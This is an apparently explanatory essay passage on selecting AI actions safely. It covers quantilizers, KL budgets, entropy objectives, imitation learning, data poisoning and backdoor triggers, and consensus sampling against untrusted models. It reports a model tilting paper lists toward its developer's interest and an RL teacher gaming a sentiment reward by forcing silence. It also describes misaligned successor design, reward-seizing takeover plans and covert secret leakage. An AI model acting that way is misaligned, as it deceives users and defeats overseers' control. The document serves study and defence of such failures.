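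Another experiment in *Value Leakage* shows how a model's preferences can affect a list. A user who had an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer asked only for relevant research papers, with short summaries. One paper argues that employees can make a job more meaningful by reshaping it, which is a reason to take the duller offer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 included it in 50% of its lists when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. If the user rolled a die to choose one paper from a list of ten, the chance of reading this one would be 5% in the first case and 1.5% in the second.

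The summaries also changed. A separate model scored them from 0 (a clear argument for staying) to 100 (a clear argument for leaving), and the average for this paper rose from 53 to 60 when Anthropic was making the offer. An agent that describes its own candidate actions can therefore also influence how the overseer judges them. The overseer could look only at the actions, but in hard cases it would lose the explanations that Christiano hoped would expose a hidden flaw.

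The agent can write the list and still have limited influence if the draw is weighted by D and any list that covers too little of D is rejected. Suppose the list must contain at least a share s of the approved distribution. Then no action becomes more than 1/s times as likely as under the conditional draw, which is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = s. With s = 1/2, the agent has at most one bit of steering per choice. This works for choosing suppliers, but a list of a few letters or programs covers a negligible share of those D might produce, so for such tasks the candidates have to come from D.

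### Training the agent to spread its choices

The alternative is to leave the choice to the agent and reward it for varying its answers. Taylor's *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes scoring the agent's whole distribution over answers, d. As in exponential weighting, the score is an average rating minus a KL penalty. The overseer gives each answer y a rating B(y), and the penalty is β points for every nat of KL divergence of d from a reference distribution r. If the overseer rated Alder and Dogwood equally and there were no penalty, the agent could pick Dogwood every time without losing points. With the penalty, any departure from the single best distribution lowers the agent's score.

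*Entropy*, written H(d), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log d(y), so eight equally likely answers have an entropy of three bits. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out, the KL penalty splits into an entropy term and a term that is an ordinary average. The score can therefore be written as

average of [B(y) + β log r(y)] under d + β × H(d).

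With the score rewritten this way, the overseer can add β log r(y) to the rating, so the agent only has to learn to maximise an ordinary reward plus the entropy of its own actions. Taylor suggested adapting Q-learning for this. The agent chooses a distribution over actions, samples an action from it, and earns a bonus if it had given that action a low probability.

A unique optimum helps only if training gets close enough to it. An agent falls short of the best score by β times its KL divergence from the optimal distribution. If an answer has a probability of one in 1,024 under the optimum, an agent that always gives that answer loses 6.9β points. If β is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 points, which imperfect training might never correct. A larger β increases the loss but also pulls the optimum closer to r, regardless of the overseer's ratings. Taylor wasn't sure that any value of β would both reward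 good work and isolate a single solution.

Current training methods give some reason to doubt that a model would spread its choices fairly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), adding the usual entropy bonus brought minimal gain, although the experiments measured task performance, not how fairly the models spread their choices.

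### Measuring the spread

Christiano's main objection was that somebody has to measure the entropy during training. The obvious method is to train a second model to estimate how likely each answer is, and then reward the agent for unlikely ones. He argued that this runs into the original problem, because if the overseer can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, the second model probably can't either, so it can't detect that the agent is giving only bad ones.

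One of Arbital's puzzles uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, for example, turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. The agent is supposed to output a random string, and a string counts as bad if the function produces it from 111 followed by some short string x. If a cheating agent picks 100 random bits for x and outputs the result, its answers have at most 100 bits of entropy. But they look uniformly random to the estimating model, so it estimates 256 bits, the same as for an honest agent. It can't penalise the cheating agent without penalising the honest one too.

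Taylor replied that the agent could output its answer one bit at a time. The agent states a probability for the first bit, an outside process draws that bit, and the agent sees the result before stating a probability for the next. The entropy is easy to estimate from the stated probabilities. This prevents the cheat in the puzzle, because an agent that has chosen a string in advance can only be sure of producing it by giving each of its bits a probability of 1, which makes the entropy zero. If the agent states even odds instead, the outside process produces a random string.

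Language models already work much like this, with tokens in place of bits. But many now write long reasoning before they answer, and they may make the choice there. The probability of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this sum as impractical to compute. Measuring only the final step would make an agent look rigid even if it had chosen fairly while reasoning. Measuring the reasoning and the answer together would credit an agent for varying its reasoning even if it always chose Dogwood.

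Taylor also suggested building the agent's distribution entirely from reversible steps, such as coin flips with known probabilities and functions that can run backwards. Such a program never discards information, so its entropy is easy to track. Christiano objected that either the answer alone must be enough to reconstruct the whole computation, which rules out a great deal of useful work, or the program ends with leftover data, which he and Taylor called "garbage". This garbage can make the measured entropy far larger than the entropy of the answers.

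Taylor proposed penalizing the agent for each bit of garbage. A thousand random bits of garbage would add 1,000 bits of entropy and a penalty of 1,000, so the agent would gain nothing by padding. The agent could reduce the penalty by compressing its garbage, perhaps with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to encode data in a shorter form and restore it.

Christiano then asked about the one-way function, and Taylor agreed that the method fails there. An agent that computes an answer from x has x left over. Since the answer determines x, keeping x adds no entropy. But recovering x from the answer requires reversing the function, so the agent can't compress x away, and all of it counts against the agent. If x has 100 bits, the method underestimates the entropy of the agent's answers by about 100 bits.

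In the puzzle about random strings, this error happens to penalise the cheat. In Arbital's companion puzzle, where the desired answers are the ones that come from the function, it penalises the honest agent. An agent that prints random bits gets full credit for variety, the honest agent gets almost none, and the overseer can't tell their answers apart. According to Arbital's article, rewarding an agent for choosing in a provably random way might solve the first puzzle but doesn't seem to generalise to very different problems.

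## Whether the base distribution can be trusted

The conditional draw and the quantilizer both limit harm to a multiple of D's own harm rate, but neither rule helps anyone determine that rate. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also warn that performance seems to improve as someone adjusts q, possibly until the system suddenly fails.

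### Where D could come from

The most direct source for the base distribution is a record of what careful people did in the same job. Using it requires trusting those people and assuming that the job hasn't changed since. If n independent actions include no harmful ones, the true harm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean records. The earlier target of one undetected harm in 500,000 draws takes about 1.5 million. Someone would also have to establish that each recorded action was harmless, which is difficult because the target concerns harms that a reviewer misses at the time. Hindsight helps a little, since a fraud from five years ago may have been discovered by now.

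A system that can only replay old replies also soon meets a complaint that isn't in its records, because no two customers write the same one. An *imitator*, a model trained to predict what a trusted demonstrator would do, can supply probabilities for new cases. How far an imitator can be trusted depends on the demonstrator and on the accuracy of the predictions.

The predictions have to be very accurate. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates a theorem by Foster and colleagues that limits how much worse an imitator can do than its demonstrator. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's average reward falls short by at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance between their runs, where R is the most a complete run of actions can earn. (Hellinger distance measures how much two probability distributions differ.) Counting a harmful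 run as a loss of 1 and any other run as 0 makes R equal to 1 and turns this into a limit on harm. To guarantee that imitation adds at most one harmful run in 10,000, the squared distance has to be no more than one in 40,000. The theorem is tight up to a constant factor, so a better proof couldn't relax this requirement much.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) describes tasks in which a learner can earn full reward without seeing any examples, yet could not match a particular demonstrator's probabilities however many examples it saw. For instance, an employee might choose among equally good suppliers by a private rule that changes with every order, so past orders reveal nothing about the next one. A wrong guess about the employee's choice is harmless in this case, but it would do harm if the employee used the rule to avoid dangers that the reward left out.

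The case for trusting imitators to avoid the worst outcomes is stronger. Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one.

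Cohen and Hutter answer six counterarguments, most of which involve one part of the imitator taking control of the rest. In Yudkowsky's version, the imitator must decide what to think about to predict well, and the part that makes those decisions has the goal of accuracy, which it could serve better by seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the imitator's own computation, so the simplest account of their consequences is that they never reach the outside world. A part that has learned this account has no reason to plan a takeover. The reply assumes that learned models favour simple accounts, which seems reasonable but is hard to check inside a real network. It also covers only extinction, and an imitator that never threatens humanity could still do lesser harm, such as leaking everybody's salary.

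A general pretrained language model can serve as the base distribution without records from the particular job. Someone writes a prompt, such as a description of a careful office manager, and the model continues it. Trust then depends on whether the prompt makes the model write as the right kind of author. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes this method but notes that the model might write as someone who wrongly thinks they are good, since such a person fits the prompt equally well.

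The remaining candidate is an older or weaker model. A model too weak to carry out a complicated deception is unlikely to propose one that works. An older model may also be more trustworthy because its training data contains less text by other AI systems. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compares the Pythia models, whose training text was collected before AI assistant transcripts were common, with the later OLMo 2, whose training text contains them. But a weak model makes more unintentional mistakes, which can fill the approved set.

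### When most approved plans are flawed

Christiano objected to Taylor's entropy proposal because buggy plans may greatly outnumber sound ones. Taylor accepted the objection in *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, adding that somebody would have to set up the problem so that the best distribution over solutions was also a desirable one. The objection applies equally to a random draw from the approved set.

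Bayes' rule gives the size of the problem. Let s be the share of draws from D that are sound and f the share that are subtly flawed, and let the overseer accept sound plans with probability a and flawed ones with probability b. If the overseer rejects everything else, the share of approved plans that are flawed is

f × b / (f × b + s × a).

Suppose 1% of draws are sound, 20% are subtly flawed and the rest are plainly bad. The overseer accepts 95% of the sound plans and 30% of the flawed ones, which is fairly good reviewing. Flawed plans outnumber sound ones by 20 to 1 before review and by 6.3 to 1 after it, so a random approved plan is flawed 86% of the time. To bring that down to 1%, the overseer would have to accept only about one flawed plan in 2,100. The 1/p limit doesn't help here, because it caps the probability of a flawed plan at almost 3, and no probability can exceed 1.

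Long plans make this worse even if D is quite competent. The next table shows the share of approved plans with at least one bug, assuming D gets each step right 90% of the time and otherwise introduces a subtle bug. The overseer catches each bug independently and approves a plan if they catch none.

| Share of bugs the overseer catches | 10-step plans | 50-step plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99.5% |
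| Half | 42% | 93% |
| 90% | 10% | 42% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Ranking the approved plans by a score helps only if flawed plans score lower than sound ones. A score learned from the overseer's judgements probably won't be lower for plans with bugs that the overseer misses.

The strength of the objection depends on how much probability D gives to flawed plans, not on how many there are. There may be a million ways to get a bridge design slightly wrong and only a few to get it right, but an imitator of skilled engineers could still give the right designs a combined probability of 99%. The objection is therefore weak for routine work that D does well, and strongest for tasks at the edge of D's ability, where people most want help from an AI. Even then, a flawed plan usually just fails without causing serious damage, and the harm limit is still useful if the flaws that do cause it are rare in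 D.

### Asking for a better author

The obvious response is to improve D, and the easiest way to do that with a language model is to prompt it to write as a more capable author. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains why this may be dangerous. A single sample from a model prompted to write as a good person is about as powerful as a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. Adding "extremely capable" to the prompt makes top human performance possible, but the model could then write as, for example, a biologist whose wonderful invention makes engineered pandemics more likely as a side effect.

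Taking the best of many samples pushes further in the same direction. The model may then write as a biologist better than any likely to exist, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and kindly biologist.

Bayes' rule applies here too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a million texts beginning with the prompt comes from a deceptive author. Deceptive authors give a brilliant answer half the time, and honest authors give one once in 10,000 attempts. Deceptive authors then write about one in 200 of the brilliant answers, which is 5,000 times their original share. If the standard rises until honest authors meet it once in 100 million attempts, while deceptive authors still meet it half the time, 98% of the answers that qualify are deceptive.

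This depends heavily on deceptive authors being much better at the task. If the most capable authors in the training data are just very good scientists, raising the standard selects good scientists. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that the training data will stay like that. It treats a language model as a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process that collects text from the internet. A prompt establishes only that certain words appeared in front of the camera, not that they are true.

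A language model infers what probably produced the words it is given, so a superb scientific paper is evidence about who, or what, wrote it. As AI systems write more and better papers, the most likely author of a superb one may be an AI, possibly one with bad intentions. A designer could ask for text from a particular website or an earlier year, but a web address or a date is only more text, and somebody could have faked it.

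Hubinger and colleagues nonetheless considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models. Their main potential solution to the problem of malign AI authors was to condition on human ones. They also thought that prediction would be easier to instil through training than any other objective they knew of, because it is so simple.

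Carey made a more basic criticism of prompts in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021). A model of human text with a prompt is like a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written that prompt, which is tiny. If the prompt has 20 words and each had a one in ten chance of coming next, q is 1/10²⁰, and the harm limit allows 10²⁰ times the harm in ordinary text. A prompt about office supplies would not come near that limit, because nearly all the harm in human writing would have to follow that one prompt. The guarantee is therefore useless here, though this doesn't show that the prompt is dangerous. Evidence that a prompt is safe has to come from somewhere else, such as testing.

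Commenters on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* mostly accept the problem but disagree about its source. One thinks the trade-off between selection and safety hardly matters compared with the possibility that the training data was never safe. On this view, quantilizers are supposed to be safer than an agent that doesn't start from a generative model, provided the data is safe and the task needs only light filtering, but they were never supposed to make a generative model safer.

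Another commenter suggests raising quality in small steps. The system prompts the model for the work of a pretty good biologist, adds the results to the training data, and repeats. The quality the model associates with "pretty good" gradually rises, though no one requests extraordinary work. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* includes a sceptical reply that a smooth path could easily lead from a median human to a very dangerous model. Gradual change at least lets people inspect each version, which a single prompt for a superhuman biologist does not. But each round trains on the model's own output, so any subtle flaw that passes review becomes part of D in the next round.

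### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Developers commonly use a KL penalty to keep a trained agent close to its base model, hoping that an agent close to a trustworthy model will be trustworthy too. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this reasoning fails when the base model is only an imitation of people the developers trust.

An agent can have a small KL divergence from an imitator that closely matches a person and still diverge greatly from that person, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a careful employee never wires money to an unknown account, but the imitator, trained on limited examples, gives this a probability of one in 1,000. The employee's KL divergence from the imitator is log(1/0.999), or 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. An agent that copies the imitator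 exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the employee, because the agent occasionally wires the money and the employee never does. An agent that wires the money every time is only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitator.

The problem arises because training penalizes an imitator for giving low probability to what the employee did, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things the employee would never do, which are the things that matter for safety. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that demonstrations are enough to calculate the expert's divergence from the learner but not the reverse, because the learner has no access to the expert's probabilities.

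*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) offers statistical guarantees in the direction that matters, but one of its assumptions limits how much likelier any complete run can be under the learner than under the expert. If the learner is at most e^G times as likely as the expert to take each action, a run of H actions is at most e^(HG) times as likely. With G = 0.01 and 1,000 actions, that limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. No such limit holds if the learner gives any probability to an action the expert never takes, so the assumption already rules out the case of the wired money.

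### A simple plan for a new situation

The main theorem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable account of how the demonstrators behave. The imitator first gives each account a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of the account's program in bits, so simpler accounts count for more. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it sees more actions.

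Suppose a program fits the records so far, such as "order paper when the shelf is half empty". A second program could predict the same actions until something happens for the first time, perhaps the first invoice in a foreign currency, and from then on predict whatever earns the most reward. Both programs predict every past action equally well, so the second program's only disadvantage is its length. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

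The same instructions can be added to every account. When the foreign invoice arrives, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the demonstrators pursuing reward by any means from then on. An agent that does this departs from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total, however long it continues. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward signal and stop people from interfering. A KL limit then rules out the dangerous policy only if it is below Δ.

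The extra instructions must describe the event and the goal, and include a fixed amount of search code. They must also include a number that combines the target reward with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. This number is the hardest part to interpret, and it could make Δ larger than one would expect for such a simple plan, although the target can be adjusted to make the number simpler.

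The result has no term for the demonstrators' good character or the amount of data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and it does so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that no dataset contains.

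The theorem is a much bigger problem for some selection rules than for others. Suppose the extra instructions take 400 bits, about as much as 50 characters of text. A random draw from the imitator follows them with probability around 1/2⁴⁰⁰, which is effectively never. A KL limit gives much less protection, because 400 bits is only 277 nats. An agent allowed 0.3 nats per action has 300 nats over 1,000 actions, and can use nearly all of them at the moment the new situation arises. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole plans adds only 3.3 bits, so it is still safe. But one that quantilizes each action separately could in principle cover the 400 bits in 121 actions, if every step towards the reward-seeking policy also ranked near the top.

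Other measures may be worse than KL. A limit on total variation distance restricts how much probability can move from some actions to others. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent maximising reward under this limit makes only reward-optimal actions more likely, even if the base distribution copies the trusted people perfectly. A limit on KL at least ensures that actions that are impossible under the base stay impossible.

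### The silent teacher

No real model is the ideal imitator of the theorem, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, which was close to the best open language models of the time. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with untuned Mixtral as the student. The agent earned a reward after each reply based on how positive the student's words were. Untuned Mixtral was also the agent's base distribution.

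A fixed KL penalty for each token didn't work. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues instead built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for each conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and dropped one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned much less than the others.

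With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into each 256-token conversation. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because once a transcript contained several empty replies, the base model assigned a high probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't force silence every time, but it used nearly its whole budget trying.

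Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less heavily optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model over 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model over 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

With the same total KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent in long conversations as in short ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20 nats. A small KL divergence per token can therefore be misleading, since an agent may use its whole budget on one early change that affects everything after it.

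Silence is a mild failure, and the agent chose it because of a quirk in the sentiment score. The experiment supports the claim that an imitator will readily continue a simple pattern that its demonstrators would never have kept up, and that an optimiser can easily find such a pattern. It doesn't confirm that high-reward policies are simple in general, which is an important step in the theorem.

### What ten nats allow

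With a budget of 10 nats, q is 1/22,026 (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026), so an agent that always stayed within a set of behaviours making up that fraction of D would use the whole budget. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept saying nothing in reply to a student's friendly remarks. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but was more than 10 nats from the people the model imitated.

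The two limits agree only in this simple case. A KL limit applies to the average log probability ratio, so an agent can far exceed that average on some decisions. Suppose an action has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under D, which has 434 zeros after the decimal point. An agent that takes this action once in every 100 decisions and otherwise follows D uses 9.9 nats, which is within a 10-nat limit. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 can multiply the action's probability by at most 22,026, so in practice it would never take the action.

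The quantilizer's cap is an advantage over a KL budget, but it doesn't correct errors in the imitation. In the example of the wired money, a 0.1-quantilizer could raise the imitator's probability of wiring it from one in 1,000 to one in 100, although the employee would never wire it. The harm limit still holds, provided that it is calculated from the imitator's harm rate and not the employee's. Suppose careful employees cause harm once in a million actions, and imitation errors add one harm in 10,000. The 0.1-quantilizer could then cause harm as often as once in about 990 actions. Imitation errors account for 99% of that limit, so hiring even more careful employees would barely lower it.

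Cohen and colleagues published the result at a conference in 2025. As a remedy, they proposed an imitator that assigns low probability wherever plausible accounts of the demonstrator disagree, and asks for help with the remaining probability. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) instead dropped the requirement to stay close to an imitator.

Their agent maximises expected reward nearly all the time. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a very large negative reward, −L, is also possible. After long experience of good rewards in familiar situations, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and a great deal to lose. If its predicted reward falls below a set threshold, it hands control to a mentor, either a human or a trusted AI. It also hands over control at random moments to learn from the mentors, with a probability that falls from 1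 in 10 at step 1,000 to 1 in 100 at step one million.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that a mentor, not the agent, is in control the first time any sufficiently simple kind of event happens. The mentors only have to know one safe action, which is easier than recognising every dangerous one. Nobody could run this agent as described, because it reasons over all computable environments. The guarantee also depends on the mentors being trustworthy, and the agent could still cause a disaster that takes a long description to specify.

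### Dispositions in the base model

A pretrained model could be a poor source for D even without an optimiser acting on it. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions with two possible actions. In one, the model chose between designing a successor that would follow its developers' goals and one that would secretly follow the model's own. The next table shows how often each base model picked the misaligned action. Only the questions in the first column were related to documents that the researchers added to the training data.

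| What the model read about AI | Related documents added | No related documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up about 1% of the training text. All the models then went through the same further training for safety and helpfulness. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained with the stories about well-behaved AI picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Changing only the final tenth of the base model's training gave much of the benefit, so a developer may be able to improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

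Picking an option in a questionnaire isn't the same as acting on it, and these models are small. The figures also describe how the models write as an *AI*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the harm rate of D depends a good deal on which character the prompt calls up, and a model that portrays AI systems as schemers may still write well as a careful bookkeeper. The paper describes the assistant before later training as pure role-play, and leaves open whether anything in the network has aims of its own, apart from the character it is playing.

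Somebody may also have deliberately planted a disposition in the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Larger training sets therefore don't dilute this kind of attack as one might expect, and a weaker model isn't safer merely because it is small.

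Clean data can even strengthen a planted disposition. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) used poisoned examples that had little or no effect when a model trained on them alone. Adding clean examples of the same kind of task taught the model a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In a harmless version, the trigger was a user's name and the behaviour was answering in German. As the clean data increased, the rate of German answers rose from 0% to 72% for prompts with that name and stayed at 0% for other names. In a version with misaligned behaviour, the rate rose from about 7% to 16% under the trigger and didn't change under an ordinary prompt.

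The paper's explanation is that the task and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so nothing in those examples links the behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task. Clean examples show the task without the trigger or the behaviour, which lets the model learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger. An auditor who tests a dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore approve data that becomes harmful as part of a larger mixture.

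A backdoor makes D's average harm rate misleading. Suppose a trigger appears in one situation in 100,000 and leads to harm 70% of the time. The average harm rate is seven in a million, and a test of 100,000 random situations has only an even chance of finding a single case of harm. Anyone who knows the trigger can put it into every request, which raises D's harm rate on those requests to 70%. The limits for the conditional draw and the quantilizer apply separately in each situation, so they give no protection when the trigger is present.

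Clean data helps if it covers the trigger. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), replacing some of the bad responses under a triggering prompt with clean ones weakened the unwanted behaviour under that prompt in every setup. The developer has to know the trigger to do this, which is realistic if the developer wrote the prompt but not if an attacker chose it.

Asking the model about its intentions may also help reveal misalignment. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports on versions of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning. One group's average misalignment score on questions about their own intentions rose from 0.02 before the fine-tuning to 0.90 after it, then fell to 0.13 after retraining for good behaviour. These models misbehaved in general and had no evident reason to hide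 it, but a model with a backdoor might describe itself as aligned unless the prompt contained the trigger.

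## Sampling when no single model is trusted

Every selection rule so far draws from a single base distribution, so its limit on harm depends on how safe that distribution is. Two methods make a weaker assumption. Consensus sampling draws from several models and requires only some of them to be safe, even if no one knows which. The pessimistic imitator compares many theories of how a trusted person behaves and requires the correct theory to be among those it treats as plausible. Both methods abstain when the models or theories disagree too much.

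### Consensus sampling

If two models independently write the same answer, there is good reason to use it even if one of them is malicious, because the other produced it as well. Long answers almost never match word for word, so Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare the probabilities that different models give to the same answer. Their algorithm takes k models, the number s of them that the operator assumes are safe, and a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round has four steps:

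1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these from smallest to largest.
3. Return y with probability (average of the s smallest) / (average of all k).
4. Otherwise discard y and start another round, or abstain if this was round R.

Suppose three models choose a supplier, and orders from Dogwood are harmful in a way the overseer can't see. Models A and B rarely pick Dogwood, and model C nearly always does. The operator sets s = 2 but doesn't know which two models are safe.

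In the first round, the algorithm happens to pick C, which proposes Dogwood. The three models give Dogwood probabilities of 2%, 4% and 90%. The two smallest average 3% and all three average 32%, so the algorithm returns Dogwood with probability 3/32, or about 9%. If the proposal had been Alder, the averages would have been 27.5% and 38.3%, and the algorithm would have returned it with probability 72%. The table covers every case.

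| Supplier | A | B | C | Drawn in a round | Returned if drawn | Drawn and returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60% | 50% | 5% | 38.3% | 72% | 27.5% |
| Cedar | 38% | 46% | 5% | 29.7% | 72% | 21.5% |
| Dogwood | 2% | 4% | 90% | 32.0% | 9% | 3.0% |

A single draw from a randomly chosen model would be an order from Dogwood 32% of the time. One round of consensus sampling produces that order 3% of the time, but it returns nothing 48% of the time.

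### Why the limit holds

The last column of the table is simply the average of the two smallest probabilities. This is true in general, because the chance of drawing y is the average over all k models, and step 3 divides by that same average. A round therefore returns y with probability

g(y) = average of the s smallest probabilities of y.

With at most R rounds, the algorithm returns y with probability at most R × g(y).

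Now take any set of harmful outputs, and call a model's chance of producing one of them its risk. For each harmful output, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over the s models with the lowest risk. Adding up over all the harmful outputs gives

chance of harm ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

This holds without anyone having to define harm or identify the safe models, and the safe models don't have to be a majority. An overseer can still review the result, and if a rejection counts as an abstention, review can only reduce the harm.

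Let Z be the chance that a round returns something, which is 0.52 in the example. All R rounds fail with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. The average risk of A and B is 3%, so Dogwood's chance is at most R × 3%.

| Rounds allowed | Dogwood returned | Limit | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3% | 48% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 6% | 23% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 12% | 5% |
| No maximum | 5.8% | none | 0% |

With no maximum, the limit is instead 1/Z times the average risk of the safe models, or 1.92 times that average in this case. Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule that always returns an output can guarantee a smaller factor. Any other such rule must give some output a higher probability than this one does, and the safe models might be exactly the s models that give that output the lowest probabilities. A stronger guarantee from the same models requires some abstention, and consensus sampling has the best worst-case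 factor for any given rate of abstention.

### How far untrusted models can steer

The untrusted models can influence which candidates are accepted. To measure this influence, Kalai and colleagues describe a second procedure with the same output probabilities. It draws R candidates from the safe models alone. Somebody who knows all the models' probabilities then considers the candidates in order, accepting each with probability (sum of its s smallest probabilities) / (sum of its probabilities under the safe models). The chance of returning y in a round is again g(y).

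The untrusted models affect only the position of the accepted candidate, which is a number from 1 to R, or R + 1 if none passes. Their influence is therefore at most log₂(R + 1) bits per prompt. This is much the same limit as for the optimiser with a short output, which could only send the number of an entry in a list of trusted draws.

With R = 1, untrusted models can only let a safe candidate through or block it, which gives them one bit per reply. With R = 4, they have 2.3 bits. A hidden 20-digit card number takes about 67 bits, so leaking it at R = 4 would take at least 29 replies. The cap restricts short choices much less. Picking one of eight suppliers takes three bits, so a cap of 2.3 bits removes less than a quarter of the models' freedom to steer that choice.

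The cap also covers only what the untrusted models add. If the prompt contains a secret, a safe model may repeat it on its own.

### How often it abstains

The abstention rate depends mainly on how much the safe models overlap. The *overlap* of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities they give that output. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same output. For A and B it is 0.50 + 0.38 + 0.02, or 0.90.

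If two of the three models are safe, a round returns an output with probability at least half the safe models' overlap. For any output, only the untrusted model can assign a lower probability than both safe models do, so the second smallest of the three probabilities is at least the smaller safe probability. The average of the two smallest is therefore at least half the smaller safe probability, and summing over all outputs gives at least half the overlap.

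If two safe models overlap by only 0.2, each round succeeds at least 10% of the time, so the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. Getting this below 10% takes 22 rounds and below 1% takes 44, which raises the limit on harm to 22 or 44 times the safe models' average risk. That may be acceptable for something safe models do once in a billion outputs, such as encoding a particular secret, but not for a mistake they make once in a hundred.

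With more models, a similar bound on abstention holds if a majority are safe. Without a safe majority, the other models can make the algorithm abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the safe models produce. The limit on harm still holds in that case, but the system is useless.

### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on strings of 64 bits. One safe source made each bit a 1 with probability 0.5, and the other did so with probability 0.52. The unsafe source put a message of 1 to 16 bits in secret positions and chose the remaining bits with even odds. An output counted as unsafe if the bits in those positions matched the message, even by accident. The experiment ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each R from 1 to 5.

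Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much more than short ones. A one-bit message appears by chance in half of all random strings, so the safe sources produce it too and there is little to suppress. A 16-bit message appears by chance in only about one in 65,000 strings, which makes it a clear sign of the unsafe source. The two safe sources overlap by about 0.87. For the longest message, the abstention formula gives an abstention rate of roughly 56% at R = 1 and 6% at R = 5.

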